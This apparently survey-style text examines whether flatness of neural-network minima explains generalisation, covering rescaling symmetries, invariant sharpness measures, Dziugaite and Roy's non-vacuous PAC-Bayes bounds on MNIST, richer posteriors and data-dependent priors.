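Take $f(x) = v\,\mathrm{relu}(ux)$, and suppose the training data require an output of 1 when $x = 1$. For positive $u$, the squared loss is $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, which is zero wherever $uv = 1$. At such a point, the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 1 \\ 1 & u^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with trace $u^2 + v^2$. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ give the same function, but the usual measures differ by a factor of about 50:

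| Quantity | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100 |
| Expected sharpness, noise of 0.1 on each weight | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| Largest rise in loss for a weight change of length 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence from a prior centred at zero with width 0.1 | 100 | 5,000 |

In general, multiplying the first layer by $a$ and dividing the second by $a$ divides the first layer's curvatures by $a^2$ and multiplies the second's by $a^2$. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has equivalent copies whose largest eigenvalue, and hence trace, is arbitrarily large. In deep networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once, so ignoring a few steep directions does not help. Worst-case sharpness also fails, because rescaling can shrink a whole layer until a small change sets it to zero, as when $v$ goes from 0.1 to 0 in the example.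 The volume of the low-loss region is infinite around every minimum (in the example, the region is a band along the curve $uv = 1$), so by this measure all minima are equally flat.

This rescaling cannot make every minimum arbitrarily flat. If the two layers contribute $H_1$ and $H_2$ to the trace, the rescaled trace is $H_1/a^2 + a^2H_2$, which is at least $2\sqrt{H_1H_2}$. In the example, the smallest trace is 2, at the balanced weights. The sharpness of the flattest rescaled copy therefore depends only on the function, while the sharpness of an arbitrary copy also depends on $a$.

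The objection also does not show that training finds the sharp copies. When training follows the gradient in very small steps, $u^2 - v^2$ keeps its initial value, so a network that starts balanced stays balanced. Sharpness could then be a fair way to compare networks with similar starting points. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, in experiments, minima that generalise well have tended to be flatter. Their argument rules out flatness as a sufficient explanation of generalisation, because two networks that make the same predictions can differ arbitrarily in flatness.

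### What happens to the bound

A PAC-Bayes bound is valid for both copies, but its value depends on which copy one uses. Noise of 0.1 on every weight is small relative to $v = 1$ but as large as $v = 0.1$, so the two stochastic networks are not equivalent. The second copy is also much further from the prior. Its sharpness and divergence are therefore both higher, which can make an informative bound vacuous.

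Rescaling the prior and the posterior together would not change the KL divergence between them. Dinh and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that KL divergence is invariant to a change of parameters, while flatness is not. In practice, the prior is a fixed Gaussian that does not change with the trained weights. A large bound on an unbalanced copy of the network therefore indicates a poor match between prior and posterior, and is not evidence of how well the network generalises.

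### Noise proportional to the weights

An obvious repair is a magnitude-aware perturbation, which sets the noise on each weight according to the weight's size. If the noise is 10% of each weight, it scales with the weights, and the expected sharpness is 0.010 for both copies. This works only if the noise is strictly proportional to the weight, and the noise levels that Neyshabur and colleagues used are not, because they include a constant part that does not rescale.

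The divergence from a fixed prior still changes. With a standard Gaussian prior (mean 0, width 1) and 10% noise, it is 4.6 for the balanced weights and 54.1 for the unbalanced ones, although the two posteriors now define the same stochastic network. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, give a similar example with noise as large as the weights, and show that the divergence grows as $a^2$.

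Making the prior's widths also proportional to the trained weights would remove the dependence on scale, but the prior would then depend on the data. The divergence would also become uninformative, because with a prior centred at zero and noise whose standard deviation is $\alpha$ times each weight's magnitude, every non-zero weight contributes $1/(2\alpha^2)$, or 50 for 10% noise, whatever the network has learned. Magnitude-aware sharpness can still be a useful predictor, as it was in Jiang and colleagues' ranking, but it does not by itself give an invariant guarantee.

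### Normalised flatness

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, let the noise level vary from layer to layer and choose it after training. As with the list of widths in the previous section, this choice has a small cost, which here grows with the number of layers and not with the number of weights. For layer $l$, let $\|W_l\|^2$ be the sum of its squared weights and $H_l$ the sum of its curvatures. In a quadratic approximation, minimising sharpness plus divergence over the noise levels gives a penalty proportional to

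$$\sum_l \sqrt{\|W_l\|^2\,H_l}.$$

Multiplying a layer by $a$ multiplies $\|W_l\|^2$ by $a^2$ and divides $H_l$ by $a^2$, so their product is unchanged. Both copies of the two-weight network therefore have the same value, $|u||v| + |v||u| = 2$. With a single noise level for the whole network, as in the quadratic example of the previous section, the penalty depends on the total trace times the total squared norm, which is 4 for one copy and about 10,000 for the other.

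The layer-wise version can still change when hidden units are rescaled individually. Suppose a network has two hidden units, all four weights are 1, and the target output is 2. Its score is 4. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, then doing the reverse for the second unit, leaves the function the same. But each layer now contains a weight of 10, and the score is 200. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that this rescaling also inflates bounds based on the norms of weight matrices. Their final measure therefore gives each row and each column of a matrix its own factor, and sets the noise variance on a weight to the product of the two. The penalty for choosing the factors grows with the number of units, which is far below the number of weights.

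They tested this measure on wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different fractions of random labels. Its correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.911, compared with 0.708 for the trace of the Hessian. Like the confusion-set experiment in the previous section, this is an easy test. The measure also depends on the curvature at the minimum, which Cheng and colleagues found unreliable for networks that fit their data well.

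### Curvature relative to Fisher information

A more ambitious repair is meant to make sharpness invariant to any smooth change of coordinates. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) measures sharpness by $\operatorname{tr}(G^{-1}H)$, where $G$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the network's predicted probabilities change as the weights change. At a minimum, a change of coordinates transforms $G$ and $H$ in the same way, so the transformation cancels in the trace.

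The proof requires $G$ to be invertible, but the rescaling symmetry makes it singular. Moving along the curve $uv = 1$ does not change the predictions, so $G$ is zero in that direction. In the two-weight example, if we treat the output as the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, $G$ equals $H$, whose determinant is $u^2v^2 - 1 = 0$. The measure is therefore undefined for the networks in the original objection. Dinh and colleagues had already noted that the natural metric on the weights of such networks is singular.

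In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal of $G$ and add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They say this estimate is only approximately invariant. On MNIST, its values are about 500 times the ordinary Hessian trace in every run for which they list both, so it adds almost no information beyond the trace. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate that gave the lowest Fisher-based sharpness also gave the worst test accuracy, 60.9%, which they attribute to unstable training.

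Their PAC-Bayes bound is not invariant either. It uses Gaussians with equal noise on every weight, and it contains the smallest eigenvalue of $G$, which changes under rescaling. For a network with an exact rescaling symmetry, that eigenvalue is zero and the bound is infinite. The formula also has sharpness in the denominator, so the bound falls as sharpness rises, contrary to the claim that flatter minima generalise better. The derivation drops the penalty for a posterior much narrower than the prior by using the inequality $x - 1 - \ln x \le x$, which is false for $x$ below about 0.37. This penalty usually makes up most of the divergence in large networks, so the result does not support a link between invariant sharpness and generalisation.

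### Divergence between functions

Predictions depend only on the function a network computes, so one can apply the PAC-Bayes theorem directly to distributions over functions. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, write the usual divergence as an exact sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_Q\|\pi_P) + \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\pi_Q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q(\cdot\,|\,f)\,\|\,P(\cdot\,|\,f))\big].$$

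Here $\pi_Q$ and $\pi_P$ are the distributions over functions that $Q$ and $P$ produce. The second term compares how $Q$ and $P$ distribute probability among the weights that compute the same function $f$. It has no effect on the error, and the bound remains valid without it. The first term is the smallest divergence from $P$ that any posterior with the same distribution over functions can have. A posterior reaches this minimum when it distributes probability among equivalent weights in the same way as the prior.

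For the two-weight network with 10% noise and a standard Gaussian prior, the divergence between functions is about 3.2 for both copies, while the divergence between weights is 4.6 for one and 54.1 for the other. Using the divergence between functions settles the objection in principle, since equivalent stochastic networks then get equal bounds. Honavar and colleagues say they are not proposing a new inequality, and Dziugaite and Roy had already observed in 2017 that the divergence between functions is the one that matters. This divergence is hard to compute, because even one path through a network contributes a product of Gaussian weights, which is not Gaussian, and different paths share weights, so their products are not independent.

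### A rescaling one can compute

Rouchouse and colleagues propose a practical compromise, which is to search for the rescaling of $Q$ with the smallest divergence from the fixed prior. Each rescaled copy of $Q$ is another posterior that defines the same stochastic network, so the resulting bound needs no penalty for the search, as with any search over posteriors. Their algorithm adjusts one hidden unit's scale at a time, using an exact formula for the best value. For a Gaussian prior centred at zero, the problem is convex in the logarithms of the scales, and the algorithm converges to the unique best rescaling. On the two-weight network, it would reduce the divergence from 54.1 to 4.6. The result stays above 3.2 because the same rescaling applies to all the weights that $Q$ might draw.

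They tested it on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, trained on 55,000 images, and on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with about 5.2 million weights. The divergence typically fell by a factor of about four and the bound by a factor of about two, as expected from a square-root bound. Some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous, but the bounds remained loose. Halving a bound slightly above 1 gives one slightly above 0.5, while the MNIST networks had a mean test error of about 2.5%.

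Some of the gain probably comes from correcting a badly chosen prior. On MNIST the prior had width 1 and the posterior noise had width 0.03, a mismatch that adds about 3.0 nats per weight to the KL divergence. Rescaling the hidden units can widen the noise on the earlier layers, which hold most of the weights, while narrowing it on the small output layer. A narrower prior might have achieved part of the same reduction without rescaling.

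### Other symmetries

Batch normalisation creates another scale symmetry. It standardises the inputs to each unit's activation function, so multiplying the weights before it by a positive constant has no effect on the network's output. Larger weights make the loss flatter without limit, so comparing networks by their flattest rescaled copies does not work here. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, therefore fold the normalisation into the adjacent weights before measuring flatness.

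Reordering the hidden units within a layer also leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of $h$ units has $h!$ equivalent orderings, and Honavar and colleagues estimate that ignoring them can add about $\ln(h!)$ to the divergence. For 600 units this is about 3,240, or 0.06 per example with 55,000 training examples, which would matter for a tight bound. But it is small compared with the logarithm of the number of possible weight settings, which is about 10.6 million for a network with 784 inputs, 600 hidden units, 10 outputs and 32-bit weights. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) compares the number of orderings with the number of weight settings and concludes that permutations do not appear to explain generalisation in vastly overparameterised networks.

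A measure that accounted for every symmetry could still predict generalisation poorly. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested rescaling-invariant sharpness measures on networks ranging from image classifiers trained from scratch to fine-tuned BERT language models. The measures did not correlate well with generalisation and tended instead to follow training settings such as the learning rate. An invariant bound also depends on how much probability the prior gives to functions like the one training found, and symmetry alone does not determine that prior.

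Dziugaite and Roy handled the symmetries in their own calculation more simply, by centring the prior on the random initial weights instead of at zero, which led to much better bounds. They chose this centre because random initialisation already breaks many symmetries by giving each hidden unit its own starting weights, and training may not undo this. They also proved that averaging a posterior over a finite set of symmetries can reduce the divergence by at most the logarithm of the number of symmetries, and judged it intractable to average over enough of them to matter.

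## Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bounds on MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy turned MNIST into a two-class problem by grouping the digits 0–4 against 5–9. They used 55,000 training images, 10,000 test images, and fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers of rectified linear units. The networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, or 6 to 43 per training image. Across six architectures, the bounds on the error of a stochastic network ranged from 0.161 to 0.223. Alquier calls the result a milestone and points out that it took many refinements beyond applying the theorem.

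### Perturbing all the weights at once

Langford and Caruana's method of testing one weight at a time fails in networks of this size. A single weight hardly affects accuracy, so the test allows an enormous amount of noise on almost every weight. Shrinking all the noise levels by a common factor afterwards does not help, because it preserves their ratios, which are uninformative. For example, if ten units compute nearly the same feature, the network can lose any one of them but not all ten, and testing weights individually cannot detect this.

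Dziugaite and Roy instead add noise to all the weights at once and adjust each weight's noise level by gradient descent on the bound. The gradient for one weight's noise level therefore reflects the effect of that noise when all the other weights are noisy too.

### The algorithm

Dziugaite and Roy start with ordinary training. They draw initial weights $w_0$ from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at two standard deviations, and run SGD for 20 passes through the data. This brings the training error to 0.002 or less.

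Next they set up the two distributions. The posterior is $Q = N(w, \mathrm{diag}(s))$, with a separate variance $s_i$ for each weight and a mean $w$ that starts at the SGD solution. The prior is $P = N(w_0, \lambda I)$, which has the same variance $\lambda$ for every weight and is centred on the random initial weights. The formula for two Gaussians becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac12\Big[\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{\lambda} + \sum_{i=1}^d\Big(\frac{s_i}{\lambda} - 1 + \ln\frac{\lambda}{s_i}\Big)\Big].$$

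They then minimise the following objective over $w$, $s$ and $\lambda$ together:

$$\breve e(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + 2\ln\big(b\ln\frac{c}{\lambda}\big) + \ln\frac{\pi^2 m}{6\delta}}{2(m-1)}}.$$

Here $\breve e(Q)$ is a surrogate for the training error. The error rate changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Dziugaite and Roy replace it with the logistic loss divided by $\ln 2$, which is smooth and at least as large as the error on every example. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality.

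The average of the loss over $Q$ is intractable, so each step draws one noise vector, adds it to $w$, and computes the gradient at the perturbed weights. On average this equals the true gradient. Noise that damages the predictions pushes $s_i$ down, while the divergence pulls $s_i$ towards $\lambda$ and $w$ back towards $w_0$. Dziugaite and Roy took 200,000 such steps for the correctly labelled data. Each step used the whole training set rather than a mini-batch, so computing the bound took about 10,000 times as many passes through the data as training the network.

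The terms involving $b$ and $c$ come from the union bound over possible widths described earlier, which allows the prior's variance to be chosen after training. The possible variances are $\lambda_j = c\,e^{-j/b}$, with $c = 0.1$ and $b = 100$, so neighbouring values differ by about 1%. Dziugaite and Roy let $\lambda$ vary continuously during optimisation, then round it to whichever neighbouring $\lambda_j$ gives the better bound.

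The last stage computes the bound, using the actual error rate instead of the surrogate. Dziugaite and Roy draw 150,000 networks from $Q$, average their training errors, and add 0.001–0.002 to allow for sampling error. They then invert the kl numerically with five steps of Newton's method. The PAC-Bayes bound fails with probability at most 0.025 and the sampling estimate with probability at most 0.01, so the final bound holds with probability at least 0.965.

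### The random initialisation as the prior's centre

The random initial weights are a valid centre for the prior because they do not depend on the images. Dziugaite and Roy chose them because they already break many of the network's symmetries.

The choice of centre for the prior has a large effect on the bound, as a rough calculation shows. In the network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the squared initial weights sum to about 583, and the optimisation starts from a prior variance of $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$. If the prior were centred at zero with that variance, the initial weights alone would contribute $583/(2 \times 0.0025)$, or about 118,000 nats, to the divergence before the network had learned anything. This is more than two nats per training image, enough to push the bound to about 0.88 even with no training errors. A wider prior would reduce this contribution but increase the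 penalty for a posterior variance smaller than the prior's. With the prior centred on $w_0$, only the changes in the weights since initialisation contribute.

### The results

In the table, all errors except those in the third column are for the stochastic network.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error of SGD network | Training error | Test error | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
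| 600 | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 1200 | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
| 1200, 1200 | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 201,131 | 1.352 |

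The entry for the first network can be checked by hand. With $\lambda = e^{-6}$, the position on the list is $j \approx 370$, so the term $2\ln j$ is about 12. The remaining logarithm, $\ln(\pi^2 \times 55{,}000/(6 \times 0.025))$, is about 15. The complexity term is therefore

$$c = \frac{5{,}144 + 27}{54{,}999} \approx 0.094.$$

We need the $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(0.028\,\|\,p) = 0.094$. For $p = 0.161$, the two parts of the kl are

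$$0.028\ln\frac{0.028}{0.161} \approx -0.049 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.972\ln\frac{0.972}{0.839} \approx 0.143,$$

which add up to 0.094, as required. Pinsker's inequality would give $0.028 + \sqrt{0.094/2} \approx 0.245$ for the same posterior, so exact inversion lowers the bound by more than eight percentage points. The optimiser minimised the looser form, which might seem wasteful. However, Dziugaite and Roy also tried an objective without the square root, which is closer to the exact bound when there are few training errors, and it made no difference.

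The divergence of 5,144 nats is about 0.011 per weight. If every weight had the same noise and the mean had stayed at $w_0$, the posterior's standard deviation would be about 90% of the prior's. So the posterior hardly differs from the prior for most weights.

Hinton and van Camp interpret the divergence as a message length, which here is about 7,400 bits. Correcting the stochastic network's mistakes on the training set takes roughly another 10,000 bits. Sending the labels directly would take about 55,000 bits, so the network compresses them. On random labels, the divergence is 290,000 bits, more than five times the length of the labels themselves.

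The figure of 1.352 for random labels is not quite comparable with the others because it is the square-root penalty alone. Dziugaite and Roy report it this way because they treat the bound as vacuous once this penalty exceeds 1. Exact inversion would give about 0.989, which is useless when guessing has an error of 0.5. They also note that the optimiser had not found the best posterior. Ideally, the training error would have risen to nearly 0.5 and the divergence fallen to nearly zero. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) reran their algorithm with some hyperparameters adjusted and obtained 0.605 on random labels. The gap between random and true labels remains, but its size depends heavily on how well the optimisation went.

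### Comparison with older bounds

The best upper bounds Dziugaite and Roy could find for the VC dimension of these networks ranged from 26 million to 187 million, hundreds to thousands of times the number of training images.

Dziugaite and Roy also tested a bound based on Rademacher complexity and the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. Rescaling hidden units leaves this norm unchanged, which makes it a stronger baseline than most norms. The bound was already vacuous at the usual random initialisation, so they reduced the initial standard deviation of the weights from 0.04 to 0.0001, but the bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data. Penalising the path norm during training kept the bound below 1 only when the penalty was so strong that the training error stayed at about 20% or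 30%, and even then the bound was no better than guessing.

The bound of 0.161 is a large improvement on these alternatives, but it is still nearly five times the stochastic network's test error and nine times the original network's.

The PAC-Bayes bound also grows slowly with the size of the network. Going from one layer of 600 units to two layers of 1,200 multiplies the number of weights by five but the divergence by only 1.7. However, the test error does not grow. Among the six architectures, thirteen pairs differ in SGD test error, and in ten of those the network with the lower test error has the higher bound. The three-layer network has the lowest test error and the second-highest bound. The test errors differ by at most half a percentage point, so this is weak evidence about how well the bound ranks networks. But it agrees with Neyshabur and colleagues' finding that sharpness and norm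 did not account for the benefit of extra width, and it means that one cannot use these bounds to choose an architecture.

### Which network the bound describes

The bound applies to the stochastic network at the end of the optimisation. This network differs from the SGD network because its weights have noise, which roughly doubles the test error, and because the optimisation has moved their mean. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, accordingly class the result among bounds for algorithms designed to optimise the bounds themselves, rather than bounds for standard training.

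Dziugaite and Roy say that moving the mean was necessary to get bounds this tight. To see how far it had moved, they measured distances from the new mean in units of the posterior noise and compared the SGD solution with 10,000 random draws from the posterior. For the true labels, no draw was closer to the mean than the SGD solution. They concluded that the SGD solution lies well inside the region the stochastic network covers.

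This test is weak in so many dimensions. With 471,000 weights, the squared distance of a random draw from the mean, measured in standard deviations, is almost always within about 1% of 471,000. The SGD solution could therefore differ from the mean by 0.99 standard deviations on every weight and still be closer than all 10,000 draws. Random noise of that size perturbs each weight independently, whereas the optimiser moves the weights together in a direction that improves the bound. The result is compatible with a small displacement, but also with a mean that is a substantially different network. On random labels, the mean moved far enough for even this test to detect it.

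Roy and Džiugaitė (2017) argue in their workshop slides, *Deep Neural Networks*, that an explanation of the form "SGD is X", where X might be implicit regularisation or a preference for flat minima, is incomplete until someone shows that X implies generalisation under realistic conditions. Their calculation addresses that step on two-class MNIST by showing that a large region of low training error, close enough to the initial weights, implies an error below about 0.2 for networks drawn from that region. Why SGD ends up near such regions remains open. They also acknowledge that the bound demonstrates some generalisation but does not account for its full extent.

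The bounds are looser on tasks harder than two-class MNIST. In the *Dissecting Hessian* rerun, the bound for a single layer of 600 units rose from 0.154 to 0.287 when the task was to separate all ten digits. The ten-digit bound for two layers of 200 units was 0.417, although the ordinary network had a test error of only 0.021.

### How much the learned variances contribute

The 2017 result combined a prior centred on the initial weights, a learned variance for each weight, a learned mean, and a two-class task. Pitas tried to separate the effects of these choices in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation* (2019), and extended the comparison in an EPFL thesis, *On Vacuous and Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2020). "Mean-field" here means that the noise on each weight is independent of the noise on the others, as in a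 Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix.

Pitas trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the original ten classes and versions merged into five or two. Pitas kept the posterior mean at the trained weights, because moving it would mean measuring the flatness of a different minimum. The thesis compares priors centred at zero and at the initialisation, each with either equal noise on every weight or learned variances. On MNIST, centring the prior at the initialisation instead of zero greatly improved the bounds, while learning the variances barely improved them with either centre. On CIFAR-10, all four combinations gave vacuous bounds.

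If equal noise does nearly as well as a separately learned noise level for every weight, the bound depends mostly on overall flatness and distance from initialisation, and hardly at all on which weights are sensitive. However, Pitas's own follow-up complicates this conclusion. In a quadratic approximation to the loss, the best variance for weight $i$ has an exact formula,

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1/\lambda + h_i/\beta},$$

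where $h_i$ is the curvature along that weight and $\beta$ is the weight given to the divergence. A weight with no curvature keeps the prior's full variance, and a weight with high curvature gets a variance of about $\beta/h_i$. Using these variances instead of the learned ones improved the MNIST bounds by 5–10%. The posterior is still a diagonal Gaussian, so at least part of the earlier failure was a failure of optimisation. Pitas had trained the variances for five passes through the data and found that more passes did not help, but Dziugaite and Roy had used 200,000.

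Pitas then estimated how much better a diagonal Gaussian could do by also choosing the prior's variances to suit the trained network. This breaks the rule that the prior must not depend on the data, so the numbers are not guarantees. They were another 5–10% lower on MNIST but still far from the test error, and on CIFAR-10 they were still vacuous. The evidence that the initialisation helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that learned variances are useless, but diagonal Gaussians do seem unable to bring the bound close to the true error.

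### Noise that is correlated between weights

Dziugaite and Roy had themselves suggested that independent noise contributes to this limit because it is a poor fit for weights that depend strongly on one another. Suppose that 100 weights affect the output only through their sum, the prior has width 1, and the network tolerates noise of width 0.1 in the direction that changes all the weights equally. Independent noise must then have width 0.1 on every weight, which adds about 1.8 nats per weight to the KL divergence from the prior, or 181 in total. A correlated Gaussian can be narrow in that one direction and as wide as the prior in the other 99, which gives a total KL divergence of 1.8 nats.

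*Dissecting Hessian* applies this idea to whole layers. It approximates each layer's Hessian by a product of two much smaller matrices, which makes the eigenvectors practical to compute, and learns a separate variance for each eigenvector instead of for each weight. The prior has the same variance in every direction, so changing coordinates leaves that variance unchanged and the divergence is as easy to compute as before. As expected, the learned variances were smaller along directions of high curvature. When the eigenvectors were updated as the mean moved, the bound fell from 0.154 to 0.120 for a layer of 600 units, and from 0.417 to 0.215 for the ten-class network with two layers of 200 units.

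Pitas obtained a smaller gain with a simpler scheme, in which only the weights entering the same unit have correlated noise. At moderate training errors, it improved on the best diagonal results, including those with the invalid prior, by 8.2% for ten classes, 7.5% for five and 4.4% for two. *Learning Capacity* (2023) describes another bound of this kind, which calculates the posterior from the Hessian with a formula and is non-vacuous for fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST. Most of the noise in that posterior lies along directions of low curvature, and the training data strongly constrain only a limited number of weight combinations.

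The posterior can also be non-Gaussian. *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow* (2019) passes Gaussian noise through invertible non-linear functions that act on the rows and columns of each weight matrix. On ten-class MNIST with 600 hidden units, the bound was 0.238 for a diagonal Gaussian, 0.217 with linear correlations and 0.204 with the non-linear functions. Changing the architecture lowered the bound far more than changing the noise distribution. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, the bound was 0.108 with the diagonal Gaussian and 0.100 with the most flexible posterior.

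These gains call for some caution because the two papers' diagonal baselines gave 0.287 and 0.238 for the same ten-class task and a single layer of 600 units, a difference about as large as the improvements they report. Their setups differ in details such as the scaling of the surrogate loss, but the comparison suggests that tuning the diagonal Gaussian well could recover part of a richer posterior's improvement over a poorly tuned diagonal Gaussian.

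Minimising the bound also produces a worse predictor. In *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow*, LeNet-5 had a test error of 0.6–0.9% when trained as an ordinary Bayesian network and 1.9–2.9% when trained to minimise the bound. A lower weight on the divergence would improve the predictions but loosen the bound.

### The best posterior for a given prior

One can also ask how low the bound would go with no restriction on the shape of the posterior. If the trade-off between training loss and divergence is fixed, the best posterior is the Gibbs distribution

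$$Q_\beta(w) \propto P(w)\,e^{-\beta\hat L(w)},$$

which reweights the prior in favour of weights with low training loss $\hat L$. The larger $\beta$ is, the more strongly the training loss counts. It is the same kind of reweighting as in the change-of-measure step of the theorem's proof.

Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, estimated this optimum for small networks. They drew approximate samples from the Gibbs distribution with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores the weights by simulating the motion of a particle across the loss surface. To get the divergence they repeated the sampling at many smaller values of $\beta$ and used an identity that Maurer and colleagues write as

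$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_\beta\|P) = \int_0^\beta \big(\hat L(Q_\gamma) - \hat L(Q_\beta)\big)\,d\gamma.$$

The divergence is thus the area between the curve of average training loss, as $\gamma$ rises from 0 to $\beta$, and its final level.

For classifying digits as odd or even, the bound was 0.164 with a diagonal Gaussian and 0.108 with the Gibbs posterior. The Gibbs posterior had almost twice the divergence, but its training error was 0.040 instead of 0.096. The diagonal Gaussian could not fit the data well without becoming too narrow, so its training error stayed high.

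| Network and task | Source | Diagonal Gaussian | Richer posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 units, two classes | *Dissecting Hessian* | 0.154 | 0.120 |
| 600 units, ten classes | *Dissecting Hessian* | 0.287 | 0.213 |
| 600 units, ten classes | *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow* | 0.238 | 0.204 |
| LeNet-5, ten classes | *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow* | 0.108 | 0.100 |
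| Small network, odd or even | Ujváry and colleagues | 0.164 | 0.108 |
| Small network, ten classes | Ujváry and colleagues | 0.207 | 0.176 |

The Gibbs figures are estimates rather than full guarantees, because successive Monte Carlo samples are not independent and nobody can completely verify that the sampler has converged. Under their most conservative assumptions, Ujváry and colleagues obtained 0.118 instead of 0.108 on the two-class task and 0.188 instead of 0.176 on the ten-class task. Both are still below the diagonal Gaussian's figures.

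The identity also clarifies what the divergence measures. If networks near the prior can fit the data easily, the average training loss falls quickly as $\gamma$ increases from zero, and the area is small. With random labels, the loss stays high until $\gamma$ is large. Maurer and colleagues argue on this basis that how well much noisier networks fit the data already indicates whether networks with low training error will generalise. Their resulting estimates were close to the test error on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and stayed above the true error for random labels. But they had to calibrate the estimates heuristically, using networks trained on random labels, whose true error is known in advance. A rigorous version would need stronger guarantees on the sampling than anyone has for real networks.

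Even with the Gibbs posterior, the bound is 0.108 for a network with a test error of 0.042. Ujváry and colleagues did not tune the trade-off between loss and divergence, so a slightly lower bound may be possible, but most of the gap must come from the prior. For Dziugaite and Roy's first network, lowering the bound from 0.161 to the test error of 0.034 at the same training error would require the divergence to fall from 5,144 nats to about 5. Roughly one in 150 networks drawn from the prior would then have to classify the digits that well, but far fewer of the networks scattered around a random initialisation do.

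## Choosing the prior, with and without training data

When the prior and the posterior have noise of the same width, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) centred the prior on the random initialisation, which leaves only the distance the weights move during training. Reducing the distance further requires a prior centred closer to the trained weights.

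Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, work out which prior is best for a given training algorithm. If the algorithm turns a training set $S$ into a posterior $Q(S)$, the prior with the smallest expected divergence is the average of these posteriors over all the training sets that the source could produce. They call this the oracle prior. It is valid because it depends on the source and not on the particular sample, but computing it requires knowing the source. Some divergence remains even with the oracle prior, because the trained weights also depend on which examples are in the sample. A prior chosen using some of those examples can reduce the divergence further.

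### Spending part of the data on the prior

The theorem only requires the prior to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. One can therefore learn a prior $P_1$ from part of the training set and compute the bound on the remaining $m$ examples. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, write the result as

$$e(Q) \le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\hat e_2(Q),\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_1) + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{m}\right),$$

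where $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}$ is the exact inversion described earlier and $\hat e_2(Q)$ is the error on those $m$ examples. The posterior may still use the whole training set.

Learning the prior from part of the data leaves a smaller $m$ for the bound. Take 50,000 examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and a divergence of 4,000 nats, all of it due to distance. Suppose learning the prior from half the data halves the distance. The divergence falls to a quarter, or 1,000 nats, while $m$ halves, so the divergence per example drops from 0.08 to 0.04. With no training errors, the bound drops from 0.077 to 0.040. Alternatively, one can keep the divergence per example at 0.08 and make the noise 29% narrower, which helps the noisy network fit the data. In general, using a fraction $\alpha$ of the data to learn the prior lowers the divergence per example if it shrinks the distance to less than $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ of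 its old value. This threshold is 71% for half of the data and 32% for nine tenths.

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which making the prior depend on some of the training data turns a vacuous bound into a non-vacuous one. A linear classifier learns from 100 examples, each with a few informative inputs and many inputs of pure noise. The algorithm passes through the data once with a step size of $1/t$ at example $t$, so the noise in the earliest examples has the largest effect on the final weights. With the oracle prior, which cannot depend on that noise, the bound is above 1. The first 24 examples account for 98% of the variance that the noisy inputs add to the weights, and the best prior that depends on them gives an expected bound of about 0.15.

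### Predicting where SGD will end

Real training also depends heavily on its early steps, and Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether this makes the final weights predictable. They trained one network on the full data and a second copy on only the first fraction $\alpha$ of it. Both runs started from the same weights and processed the same examples in the same order until that fraction ran out. The posterior was a Gaussian centred on the full run's weights, and the prior was a Gaussian with the same noise centred on the partial run's.

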